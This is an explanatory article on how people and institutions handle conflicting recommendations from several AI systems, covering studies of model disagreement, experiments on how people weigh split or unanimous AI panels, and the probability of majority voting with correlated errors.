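# How users and institutions resolve conflicting recommendations from multiple AI agents

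## What are conflicting AI recommendations, and where do they come from?

AI recommendations conflict when two or more AI systems answer the same question and their answers cannot all be true or cannot all be followed. An AI system here is a program that answers questions or acts for a user, and it can be called an "agent" when it acts or represents someone. Such conflicts are more common now that people can easily ask several systems at once. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, point to workspaces that send one prompt to several language models and show the answers side by side. They also note that Hugging Face, a public library of models, lists more than 120,000 language models.

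A patient might ask three AI assistants whether she can take two medicines together and get two yeses and one no. She has no training in pharmacology and cannot verify any of the answers independently of the assistants. If all three interpreted the question the same way, at least one is wrong, but she cannot tell which from the answers alone.

The patient knows that at least one system in the panel (the set of systems she asked) is wrong, but she must choose one answer, or combine the answers into one, without knowing the correct answer. A researcher who tests AI systems is better placed, because they have an answer key and can count each system's mistakes.

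### How often systems disagree

*Beyond Benchmarks* (July 2026), a study from the fact-checking company Lenz, counted how often five AI models disagreed about the same claims. With web search switched on, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research and Grok 4.5 each had to give one of five labels, from True to False, to 1,000 recent claims that users had submitted to the company's platform. All five returned a usable label for 997 claims. On 632 of those (63%), the models did not all choose the same label.

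That figure counts small differences along with large ones. Sorting the claims by the gap between the two furthest-apart labels gives a more useful picture:

| Widest gap on the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, all five agree | 365 | 37% |
| One step (e.g. True and Mostly True) | 400 | 40% |
| Two steps (e.g. True and Mixed) | 123 | 12% |
| Three steps (e.g. True and Mostly False) | 75 | 8% |
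| Four steps (True and False) | 34 | 3% |

Most of the disagreement is about degree, which many users could accept. Only 34 claims produced the patient's kind of conflict, a flat yes against a flat no. A yes-or-no question would remove some disagreements, because True and Mostly True would both count as yes, but it would also turn some of the middling splits into direct contradictions. The panel disagreed most about health claims. Of the 181 it rated, it disagreed on 75%, and by two or more steps on 30%.

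The study measures disagreement rather than error because it has no human verdicts for comparison. Still, if each claim has one best label, at least one model is wrong whenever the models disagree. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the task and would appear with any raters; human annotators also sometimes disagree on AVeriTeC, a public fact-checking dataset. An earlier edition, from May 2026, used four labels and a different set of models, so its figures are not comparable with these. Lenz sells fact-checking, which gives it some reason to prefer a high disagreement rate, but it published the verdicts claim by claim, so anyone can recount them.

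The models' stated confidence is of limited help to a user with a single answer, because they rated 76% of their answers 9 or 10 out of 10. Confidence is more informative across a whole panel. Gaps of two steps or more fell to 3% of claims when all five models rated their confidence at least 9, and rose to 54% when at least one model rated it 6 or less. These figures measure agreement between models and don't show whether the models are right when they agree.

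### Why systems disagree

The cause of a conflict matters to the user because different causes call for different responses, and some of the responses are cheap.

The simplest source of conflicting recommendations is random variation. A language model writes by sampling each piece of text from a probability distribution, so the same question can get a different answer the next time. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six free assistants how to dose two antibiotics for patients with acute kidney injury. Each of the six investigators also gave the same cases to one assistant three times, using a new browser session each time. Across these repeats, the highest recommended daily dose exceeded the lowest by between 0% and 1,000%, so at the extreme it was eleven times as large. The study used few cases and assistant versions from summer 2025. Experts also often give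 a range for such doses, but no clinician would accept a range that wide.

Newer models also vary from run to run. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports two runs of Claude 4.7 on whether HTTPS, the encrypted connection that browsers use, makes a website safe. According to one answer, HTTPS guarantees encryption and validation of the domain; according to the other, it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9 for quality. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), ten runs on identical patient data produced highly consistent output for only 27 of 190 patients. *Beyond Benchmarks* put each claim to each model once, so an unknown part of its 63% is variation between runs.

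It helps to ask again in several fresh conversations. If the assistant that told the patient no now tells her yes, the conflict may have arisen by chance. However, a consistent answer is only weak evidence of a correct one. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested Gemma 2, a small open model, on 200 medical exam questions, each phrased five ways. On 77 of the questions, the model chose the same wrong option all five times.

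Systems may also disagree because they had different information. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) submitted 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.4 with web search, three times through the ChatGPT website and three times through the developer interface (API). They measured overlap as the number of pages two answers both cited, divided by the number of pages either one cited. Overlap averaged only 17–18% between repeats through the same channel and 10.9% between answers from different channels. Changing the channel affected the medical content much less. The clinical concepts named in the answers overlapped by about 62% within a channel and 59% across channels. Two assistants that cite different pages can therefore still give similar advice, so it makes sense to read the pages before blaming them for a disagreement.

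A system's answer depends on more than its search results. Pu and colleagues note that the operator's standing instructions, memories of earlier chats and connected health records can all change an answer even when the user's wording stays the same. They kept memory and records out of their experiment, so differences in ordinary use could be larger. The patient may have told one assistant about her weak kidneys months ago and never mentioned them to the other two. The useful step here is to give every system the same documents and the same facts about the patient, then see whether they still disagree. There is some reason to expect this to improve the answers as well as bring them closer together. Selected evidence can help models check facts, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, which describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000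 political claims that professional fact-checkers had already rated.

Differences in training are harder to remove. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions in 14 disciplines) and GPQA (448 expert-level science questions). Among models that answered more than 60% of questions correctly, any two disagreed on 16–38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17–32% of the GPQA questions. Every model received the same prompts and ran without random sampling, so chance does not explain the disagreement. Two models can disagree only where at least one is wrong, but models with similar scores can miss different questions. If each is right 70% of the time, they could disagree on no questions if they make identical mistakes, or on as many as 60% if they never miss the same question.

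Yang and Wang also show how disagreement between models affects a conclusion that rests on many small judgments. They took a school literacy trial in which human graders had scored pupils' essays, had eight models score the essays instead, and recalculated the effect of the programme. The estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 across the models, compared with 0.44 using the human scores. Rescoring the essays with the same models would not have closed that gap, because each model has its own consistent pattern of errors. A user who faces this kind of conflict needs to know which system has the better record on similar questions, but often has no such record to consult.

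Some conflicts arise because a question or claim can be read in more than one way. One claim in *Beyond Benchmarks* was "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world." Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled it True, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 Mostly True, and the other two False. This is probably because "illegal" can mean that no state recognises ownership of people, or that every state has a criminal law against it. The different labels may not reflect any disagreement about the facts. The patient's question is also ambiguous. "May I take these together?" could mean in the same hour or in the same month, at the usual dose or at hers, and the correct answer could be yes for one reading and no for another.

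She can add the missing details to her question and put the new version to all three. A model can help her rewrite it. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026) describes an invented case in which a 23-year-old woman asks whether retinoids, a class of acne drugs that can harm an unborn child, are safe. It illustrates how a model might help the woman add the information that her safety depends on. A single invented case doesn't show how often the method works.

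Assistants may also serve different people. Suppose that one of the two that answered yes belongs to an online pharmacy that sells both medicines, or that the one that answered no belongs to an insurer that would rather not pay for the second. The operator's instructions can bias an answer without making it dishonest, and operators do not publish all of those instructions. The patient should find out whom each system serves and who pays for it. When an operator gains from having its system believed, every method of settling a conflict faces further problems.

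Finally, systems can agree on the facts and still weigh them differently. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against his will or discharging him. Twelve models answered each case ten times, and 25 physicians in the United States answered each case once. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Eleven of the 12 models made the same choice all ten times in the typical case.

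To see what lay behind the choices, Chandak and colleagues marked how each option bears on four values: the patient's autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoidance of harm, and justice. An option scores +1 on a value that it promotes, −1 on one that it violates and 0 otherwise. Subtracting one option's scores from the other's gives a difference Δ for each value, and the statistical model is

log-odds of choosing the first option = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄,

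where the log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of choosing that option over the chance of not choosing it. The weights w that best fit a model's 50 sets of choices, rescaled into shares of 100%, stand for its priorities. Four of the models, GPT-5.2 among them, put between 6% and 13% on autonomy, where the physicians as a group put 44%. The exact shares are shaky. When other physicians redid the marking, the top-ranked value changed for half of the models, though the models furthest from the physicians stayed much the same.

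More facts about the patient would not settle this kind of conflict, and polling more AI systems would only show which priorities are common among them. She can ask each assistant what it prioritized and then decide by her own priorities. This is feasible because the models' written answers usually discussed values on both sides before stating a choice.

### Probability, prior and posterior, independence

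When a question has a true answer, probability can show how much conflicting answers should change a person's belief. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely something is, given what one knows. The patient's prior is her probability that the two medicines are safe together before she asks anyone, and her posterior is her probability after she has heard the answers. Bayes' rule is used to calculate the posterior from the prior. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the thing were true than if it were false.

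For example, suppose each assistant is right 80% of the time, whether or not the medicines are safe. A yes is then four times as likely if they are safe as if they are not (0.8 against 0.2), and a no is a quarter as likely. If the patient starts with a 50% belief that they are safe, her prior odds are 1, and two yeses and a no give 1 × 4 × 4 × ¼ = 4, which is a posterior of 80%. If she starts at 10%, because she knows that her heart medicine mixes badly with most things, her prior odds are 1 to 9, and the same three answers bring them to 4 to 9, or about 31%. She can then reasonably think the medicines are probably unsafe together, even though two of the three assistants said they were safe.

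The multiplication relies on statistical independence. Two events are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other, as with two coin tosses, and the chance of both is then the product of their separate chances. For the assistants, this means that someone who already knows whether the medicines are safe could not predict one assistant's answer any better by hearing another's. Two such assistants would both be wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. But if both yeses came from the same web page, the second adds nothing, the calculation becomes 1 × 4 × ¼ = 1, and the patient is back at the 50% she started from. Real systems tend to be wrong on the same questions, which researchers call correlated errors, so a second yes normally counts for more than nothing but less than a full vote.

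### Ways of settling a conflict

The simplest way to settle the patient's conflict is a majority vote, in which two yeses beat one no. This is an aggregation rule, a fixed procedure for turning several answers into one. A user who knows which systems do better can give their votes more weight. In a discussion, the systems read one another's answers and revise their own until they agree or time runs out. In a debate, two systems defend opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Someone who cannot follow the arguments can still choose a source by its record and interests. The remaining option is escalation, which passes the conflict to a person or body with the authority or means to settle it, which for the patient could be a pharmacist.

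## What do people do when AI systems contradict each other?

A person who gets conflicting answers can read them and choose whichever seems right, without any formal method. Psychologists have studied for decades how people do this with human advisers, and researchers now run the same kind of experiment with AI advice.

### The judge-advisor experiment

In a judge-advisor experiment, each participant answers a question alone, sees the answers of one or more advisers, and then gives a final answer. The participant is called the "judge" because the final answer is theirs. (In a debate between AI systems, the judge instead hears arguments for both sides.) Recording the first answer lets researchers distinguish people who changed their minds after the advice from people who already agreed with it.

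Two measures describe how well people use advice when it contradicts their first answer:

- The switching rate covers cases where the advice was right and the person was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the advice.
- The keeping rate covers cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept their own answer.

An ideal judge would score 100% on both. Someone who always obeys scores 100% on switching and 0% on keeping, and someone who never listens scores the reverse. A low keeping rate is a sign of over-reliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong and one's own answer was right. If a change in the advice raises one rate and lowers the other, it may only have made people more or less obedient. On yes-or-no questions the two rates also determine accuracy. If the advice is right in a share p of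 the disagreements, then

share of final answers that are right = p × switching rate + (1 − p) × keeping rate.

Older research with human advisers found that people give their own opinion too much weight. According to the review in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), they heavily discount advice that is far from what they already think. People with several advisers also like to weigh the opinions and choose among them, but Tsuchiya and Baba note that this rarely beats a simple average of the opinions.

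Averaging two estimates never does worse, in the long run, than picking one at random. Suppose a repair will cost $100. If two mechanics estimate $90 and $120, the average of $105 is off by $5, while the individual estimates are off by $10 and $20. If they estimate $110 and $120, the average is off by $15, and so is a random pick in the long run. Picking one estimate does better only for someone who can often tell which mechanic is right. Yes-or-no answers can't be averaged, so the patient with three assistants would have to count votes instead.

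Other people's answers can also sway someone who has good reason to trust their own. In Solomon Asch's experiments, participants did an easy visual task after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer, and on average they went along with it in 37% of trials. Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people assume that the others probably know better, from normative conformity, in which they want to avoid disapproval for standing out. It wasn't obvious that either would apply to a panel of AI systems.

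### Panels of one, three and five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba tested this with 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site, 260 in the main experiment and 88 in a follow-up. Each person made 50 yes-or-no predictions in one of three tasks: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in about 1994, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. Participants in the main experiment had one, three or five AI advisers.

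The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that make a prediction by running a series of tests on the profile. GPT-4o turned each tree's main reasons into a short explanation. Tsuchiya and Baba picked trees that each got 35 of the 50 cases right (70%) but differed on individual cases. Participants averaged 64% before they saw any advice.

People did better with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. They got about 73.7% right with three and 70.6% with one in the income task. In the dating task, the median participant got about 68% right with three and 64% with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference in the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task, although the difference in the dating task was close to significant. Each group had only 26 to 32 people, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

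Anyone who copied a single adviser on every question would have scored 70%, which makes these scores less impressive. People with one adviser in the income task scored about the same, and the median participant in the dating task scored lower even with three. Only the income group with three advisers did clearly better.

### Unanimous and split panels

The panel's agreement affected people much more than its size did. The table gives the two rates for panels of three, where "the panel" means the majority of its members.

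| Task | Panel | Switched to a right panel | Kept a right answer against a wrong panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 21% |
| Income | Split 2–1 | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending | Split 2–1 | 31% | 75% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 32% |
| Dating | Split 2–1 | 37% | 65% |

In the income task, people who had the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three advisers gave the wrong one, and 60% of the time when one adviser agreed with them. But when one adviser agreed with a person's wrong answer, that person was also much less willing to switch to the majority's right one. The other two tasks show the same pattern, so a dissenting adviser seems to have made people less likely to follow the majority without making them much better at telling good advice from bad.

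The 21% is also less damning than it looks. Participants couldn't tell which unanimous panels were wrong, and following unanimous advice was sensible because the advice was usually better than their own judgment. Tsuchiya and Baba acknowledge that heavy reliance on unanimous panels raised accuracy overall. Following unanimous advice is dangerous when the advisers share a mistake, because the user then has no sign of the error in the advice.

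With five advisers, people again kept their own answers more often when the panel was more divided. In the reoffending task, they switched to the majority's answer in 67% of disagreements when the panel was unanimous, 38% when it split 4–1 and 21% when it split 3–2. The figures were 65%, 42% and 28% in the dating task, and 88%, 74% and 30% in the income task, where the drop from 88% to 74% was not statistically significant.

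Final answers were more accurate than first answers in all three tasks after a 4–1 split, but in none of them after a 3–2 split. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to hesitation and confusion. People's confidence did fall after 3–2 splits in two of the tasks, for example from 3.79 to 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 6 in the income task. But cases that divide five advisers almost evenly are probably also hard cases, in which the majority is right little more than half the time and following it helps little. If the advisers' errors were independent, a 3–2 split would be exactly as informative as a 2–1 split, because both leave a margin of one vote. People did benefit from 2–1 splits, which favours Tsuchiya and Baba's explanation. However, these trees were trained on the same 500 cases, so their errors were probably not independent, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

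People seem to have followed unanimous panels mostly because they took agreement as a sign of truth. Every group's average rating of the pressure they felt from the AI was between 1.1 and 1.6 out of 6, and groups with panels felt no more pressure than groups with one adviser. Some participants described counting votes, though one wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring." Tsuchiya and Baba argue that people were influenced by a mix of vote-counting and social conformity. They base this partly on a finding that people who felt more pressure, or who thought the AI more intelligent, switched more often. That relationship was significant in three of their 18 comparisons, and about one would be expected to be significant by chance.

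Giving the three advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone in the follow-up made no measurable difference to accuracy or to how often people followed them. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied a different setting, in which people and language-model agents exchanged descriptions in pairs over 40 rounds. There, people were less willing to adopt input from partners they took to be AI, but this reluctance weakened in groups with a high proportion of agents.

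### Second opinions

Lu and colleagues studied the more ordinary situation in which people, like the patient, see the AI's recommendation without first writing down their own answer. American crowd workers judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with help from an AI model that was right on 15 of them. Some also saw a second opinion from another crowd worker. The researchers chose the workers who gave second opinions by how often they agreed with the AI, which was about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time.

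The switching and keeping rates can't be calculated without a first answer, so Lu and colleagues counted how often people followed the AI when it was wrong (their definition of over-reliance) and rejected it when it was right (under-reliance). In the first experiment, with 428 people, second opinions reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance. Even when the second opinions came from the workers who agreed with the AI most, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6.

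That sounds like a good trade, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. Over 20 reviews, a 12-point improvement on 5 wrong recommendations gains 0.6 of a correct answer, and a 6-point loss on 15 right ones costs 0.9. The experiment accordingly found no significant change in accuracy. For an AI that is right a share a of the time, the trade pays off only if

12 × (1 − a) > 6 × a,

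which means that a must be below about two-thirds. This assumes that people would react in the same way to a better or worse AI. A more accurate second adviser would also contradict a correct AI less often, which would reduce the cost.

The statistical model that Lu and colleagues fitted to individual reviews shows that the loss came from people doubting the AI after a disagreement nearly as much when it was right as when it was wrong. For a typical person and review, the chance of following a correct AI fell from about 87% without a second opinion to 67% when one of the high-agreement workers contradicted it. When the AI was wrong, the chance fell from about 79% to 55%.

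The second experiment, with 516 people, tested whether the source of a second opinion matters. Lu and colleagues showed the same crowd workers' judgments but told some participants that another AI model had produced them. The label did not detectably change how much people relied on the first AI. Second opinions again failed to improve accuracy, and in two of the four versions they significantly reduced it.

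Letting people ask for a second opinion worked somewhat better. In a third experiment, with 336 people, only about a third of those who had the option ever used it. Thirty-one people asked at least once and got second opinions that usually agreed with the AI. Their over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% for matched participants without the option, and their under-reliance was not significantly higher. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, but this difference could be chance. People who ask for a second opinion may also differ from others in ways the matching did not account for.

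### When agreement persuades and disagreement does nothing

People who followed agreement in the experiments so far may have been responding to useful information, since real panels tend to be right more often when they agree. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) removed this link between agreement and accuracy to see whether people would respond to agreement anyway.

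Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people with some experience of buying or assessing used cars to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. All of them saw an overall verdict on each car from GPT-5.1. Half also saw two component verdicts, one that GPT-5.1 had based on the photographs alone and one on the specifications alone. The researchers selected the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the component verdicts agreed, which meant participants could not use agreement to judge whether to trust the overall verdict.

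They still trusted it more. When the components agreed, showing them to people increased how often they followed correct verdicts, from 70.8% to 80.0%, but reduced how often they overrode wrong ones, from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the components disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. People overrode 46.2% of wrong verdicts without seeing the disagreement and 46.7% when they saw it.

Written explanations improved accuracy slightly, mainly because people followed correct verdicts more often. There was no clear sign that explanations helped people catch errors. The group that saw both components and explanations got 66.9% right, compared with 61.8% for the group that saw only the overall verdict. Every group would have been more accurate if it had accepted all of the AI's verdicts.

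Disagreement had no effect here, which is odd given its large effect on Lu and colleagues' participants. One possible reason is that the car buyers also saw an overall verdict, which may have looked as if the system had already dealt with the conflict, while the film reviewers saw two opinions and nothing that reconciled them. Mishra and colleagues suggest that their participants may not have known what the disagreement meant, because the interface never explained it and nobody learned afterwards whether a verdict had been right. The photo assessments also leaned towards calling prices reasonable, which may have made a conflict seem less informative. The finding about wrong verdicts is based on only eight wrongly judged cars of each type, so the exact percentages could easily change with other cars.

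Contradictions can be more useful when they appear inside an answer. Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which inconsistencies within a single explanation made people rely less on incorrect answers in particular. In a study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT, and inconsistencies were among the main features that they said affected their reliance. Noticing these features didn't reliably protect people from errors. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine.

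### Advisers that share a person's reasons or conclusions

When AI systems disagree about values, accuracy can't determine which one a person should follow. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied which advisers people prefer in such cases. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work.

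Three AI advisers answered each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option but argued from the competing value. The third recommended the opposite option but argued from the participant's values. For example, it argued that caring about a friend also means not overextending oneself, so it is fine to stay home and work.

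When people chose which adviser to ask, they picked the one that shared their values but favoured a different option 40% of the time. They picked the adviser that shared both their values and their favoured option 31% of the time, and the one that shared only the option 29% of the time. This suggests that many people don't mind being contradicted, and may even seek it out, when the argument starts from something they care about.

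The preference weakened when participants chose advisers for new tasks, some of which gave the AI more control. The adviser that shared both reasons and option gained 12.9 percentage points relative to the one that shared only reasons, and no adviser was reliably ahead. The share of people who declined to use any adviser rose as the AI got more control, from 12% when they would only consult it to 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them.

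Park and colleagues inferred each participant's favoured option from the questionnaire and didn't ask what they would do, so the "contradicting" adviser may sometimes have recommended what the person already wanted. The study measured which advisers people liked, but people can like an adviser without changing their minds or making better decisions.

### How far these results carry over

None of these experiments had people compare answers from several commercial chatbots. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers were decision trees, the "other AI" in Lu and colleagues' experiment was a crowd worker labelled as an AI, and the components in the car study came from the same model. Tsuchiya and Baba also made the trees equally accurate, so participants could gain nothing by working out which was best. A patient choosing among three real assistants might gain a lot from knowing which is most accurate, but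 she may have no way to find out.

The questions were also simpler than most real ones. A panel of three always has a majority on a yes-or-no question, but three assistants can each recommend a different treatment. Participants couldn't ask one adviser to respond to another's argument. They were mostly crowd workers doing many short tasks for modest pay, and someone worried about her own medicines would probably read more carefully. Careful reading could make disagreement more useful to her or more distressing, and these experiments can't show which.

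The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to transfer. Even within one experiment, people kept a right answer against a unanimous wrong panel 21% of the time on the income task and 42% on the reoffending task. There is better evidence that people follow advice more when they see advisers agree. Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment and the car study both found this, with different kinds of AI, different tasks and participants in different countries. Lu and colleagues' study is a partial exception, because participants followed the AI no more when a second opinion agreed with it than when there was no second opinion. The evidence on disagreement is more mixed, and the effect of disagreement probably depends on whether people can tell what it means.

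### Showing or hiding dissent

Developers of products that consult several AI systems must decide whether to show users the minority's answer. The formula for accuracy gives a rough estimate of the effect of hiding it, assuming that people who don't know about a 2–1 split would respond as Tsuchiya and Baba's participants did to a unanimous panel. In the income task, hiding the dissent would raise accuracy if the majority was right in more than 47% of its disagreements with the user. The threshold is about 59% for reoffending and 60% for dating. Hiding dissent would thus tend to help users who are less accurate than the majority and hurt those who are more accurate.

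This calculation leaves out two drawbacks of hiding dissent. People became more confident after unanimous advice and less confident after split advice, so hiding dissent would leave them more confident than the panel's answers justify. Participants in the experiments also couldn't look up the answer or pass the question to an expert. The patient can ask a pharmacist, and she is more likely to do so if she sees two yeses and a no than a single yes. The dissent may help her mainly by prompting her to check, which none of these experiments measured.

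A product that shows dissent should also help users interpret it. Mishra and colleagues propose showing the component verdicts only when they conflict, saying what a conflict implies about reliability, and explaining why the components differ instead of giving each one's case separately. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest laying out the advisers' reasons so that users can compare them easily. These proposals still need testing. Users could also better judge whether dissent is worth acting on if they saw how often the majority is wrong when the systems split in that particular way.

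## How much does it prove that most of the systems agree?

How often a majority is wrong depends on how accurate the systems are, how their votes divide, and how often they make the same mistakes. Accuracy and the vote split are easy to put into a calculation, but the overlap in mistakes has to be measured. Measurements so far suggest that language models share many of their errors.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

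The classic argument for majority voting is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Every voter has the same chance p of being right, and p is above 50%. The voters' errors are also independent. Under these conditions, the majority of an odd number of voters (three or more) is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. For n voters,

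P(majority right) = Σ [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where each term is the chance that exactly k voters are right. The theorem holds because the share of right votes in a large group is nearly always close to p, which is more than half. If p were below 50%, a large group would nearly always be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose each of the patient's three assistants is right 70% of the time. All three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4%. The majority would be right in 83.7% of cases with five such assistants and in 95% with fifteen.

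### What a particular vote is worth

The 78.4% is an average over every way the vote could go, but the patient knows how hers went. Suppose she started with a 50% belief that the medicines are safe together, and her assistants then gave two yeses and a no. Three such assistants split 2–1 in 63% of all cases, with the majority right in 44.1% and wrong in 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 18.9%. Her majority therefore has a 44.1 / 63 = 70% chance of being right, the same as a single yes. If all three had agreed, the chance would have been 34.3 / (34.3 + 2.7) = 92.7%.

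Each yes multiplies the odds that yes is correct by 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33, and each no divides them by the same amount. Only the margin matters, so an 8–7 yes vote among fifteen assistants gives a 70% probability, the same as a single yes. If a product reports that "most models say yes" without giving the count, the probability could be anywhere from 70% to near certainty.

### When the answers are not independent

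If the two assistants that answered yes run on the same model and always give the same answer, the patient is back at 50%, as she was when both yeses came from one web page.

Real systems are rarely exact copies of each other. Suppose instead that all three assistants take their answer from one shared source, such as a web page, half the time and answer independently the other half. The shared answer is right 70% of the time, so each assistant is as accurate as before.

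| Three assistants, each right 70% of the time | Always independent | Shared answer half the time |
|---|---|---|
| How often all three agree | 37% | 68.5% |
| Chance that a unanimous answer is right | 92.7% | 76.1% |
| Chance that a 2–1 majority is right | 70% | 70% |
| Chance that the majority is right overall | 78.4% | 74.2% |

Unanimous agreement becomes much more common and is much weaker evidence that the answer is right. A 2–1 majority is still as strong evidence as before, but only because the assistants in this example can't split unless they answer independently.

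Adding more assistants would not solve the problem. Fifteen independent answers almost never all match, so when a panel of fifteen is unanimous, it has nearly always drawn the shared answer. Its verdict is then right barely more than 70% of the time, less often than that of a unanimous panel of three. The majority's accuracy could also never exceed 85%, however large the panel, because half of the time the whole panel depends on a source that is wrong in 30% of cases. Real dependence is less all-or-nothing than this, but extra votes still cannot remove an error that every member shares.

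Systems with no source in common can also be wrong on the same question, because some questions mislead most of them. If each assistant has only a 40% chance of being right about a particular pair of medicines, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of fifteen 21%. Even assistants that are right 70% of the time on average can do this badly on some questions, and the patient can't tell from the votes whether hers is one of them.

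### Do followers add anything?

Philosophers have argued over the same question about human experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a layperson who can't judge a dispute between two experts should side with the one more experts support. He thought the number of supporters is often weak evidence. A guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. A rumour is no more credible because four people repeat it if they all heard it from the same source.

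Goldman's formal argument uses the likelihood ratio, the factor by which Bayes' rule multiplies the odds. When X and Y both believe a claim H, the ratio is

[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)].

The left-hand fraction is the value of X's opinion, and the right-hand one is what Y's agreement adds. A blind follower agrees with X whether or not H is true, so the right-hand fraction is 1 / 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y repeats only 80% of X's opinions, whether or not they are true, because 0.8 / 0.8 is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

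A second source's agreement adds evidence only if that source is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second source may have reached the same belief by a separate route, such as an independent experiment. Or it may have started from the first source's reasons but checked them closely enough that it would have caught a mistake.

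In the half-shared example, the first yes multiplies the patient's odds by 2.33, the second by 1.31 and the third by only 1.05. Her belief rises from 50% to 70%, then 75%, then 76%. Goldman's formula therefore covers cases where an extra yes counts a little, as well as cases where it counts fully or not at all.

A small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other. Goldman argues, for example, that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them. Laypeople often have little evidence about which experts are independent of each other, and without it Goldman sees little justification for siding with a modest majority. He suggests looking at other evidence, such as the experts' track records and interests.

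Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that an expert's followers sometimes add evidence. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his reasoning with the example of a weather forecaster whose predictions sensible people repeat because they know her record. These people may be good judges of forecasters even if they are bad at forecasting the weather. A listener who isn't sure how reliable the forecaster is can therefore learn something from their trust in her. Coady objects that Goldman's calculation leaves this out because it treats her reliability as already known.

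Barnett's *Belief Dependence* answers a similar argument by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey and does much to resolve the dispute between Goldman and Coady. His test is whether an observer could have predicted the agreement. Suppose Chad copies Beth's exam answers, but only if he has decided that she is good at logic. If the observer doesn't know what Chad decided, finding that their answers match is a reason to trust Beth more. If the observer already knows that Chad trusts Beth, the match was certain and adds nothing. Chad's good opinion of Beth is still evidence, but it would be just as strong if he had missed the exam.

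The same reasoning applies to AI products. If a hospital builds its assistant on a commercial model, that is some evidence that the model is good, at least if the hospital tested several. But once a patient knows which model the hospital chose, she learns nothing more when the hospital's assistant and the original model agree about her medicines.

Barnett also shows that opinions can depend on each other even when nobody has copied anyone. In his example, one person judges a chicken to be female by its head movements, and millions of people judge it to be male by its strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and everyone applies their method correctly. The chance that the chicken is male is only 50%, because the millions have in effect made one observation. Language models trained on similar text with similar methods could resemble the people who all watch the strut.

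Occasional disagreement doesn't prove independence either. In Barnett's example, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, when he gives the opposite answer. He will often be right and will sometimes disagree with her, but someone who has already seen Beth's answer learns nothing from Chad's except whether he rolled a six.

### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and choose an output by vote. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that such versions fail independently. They ran a million test cases on each of 27 versions of one program, written separately by students at two universities. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

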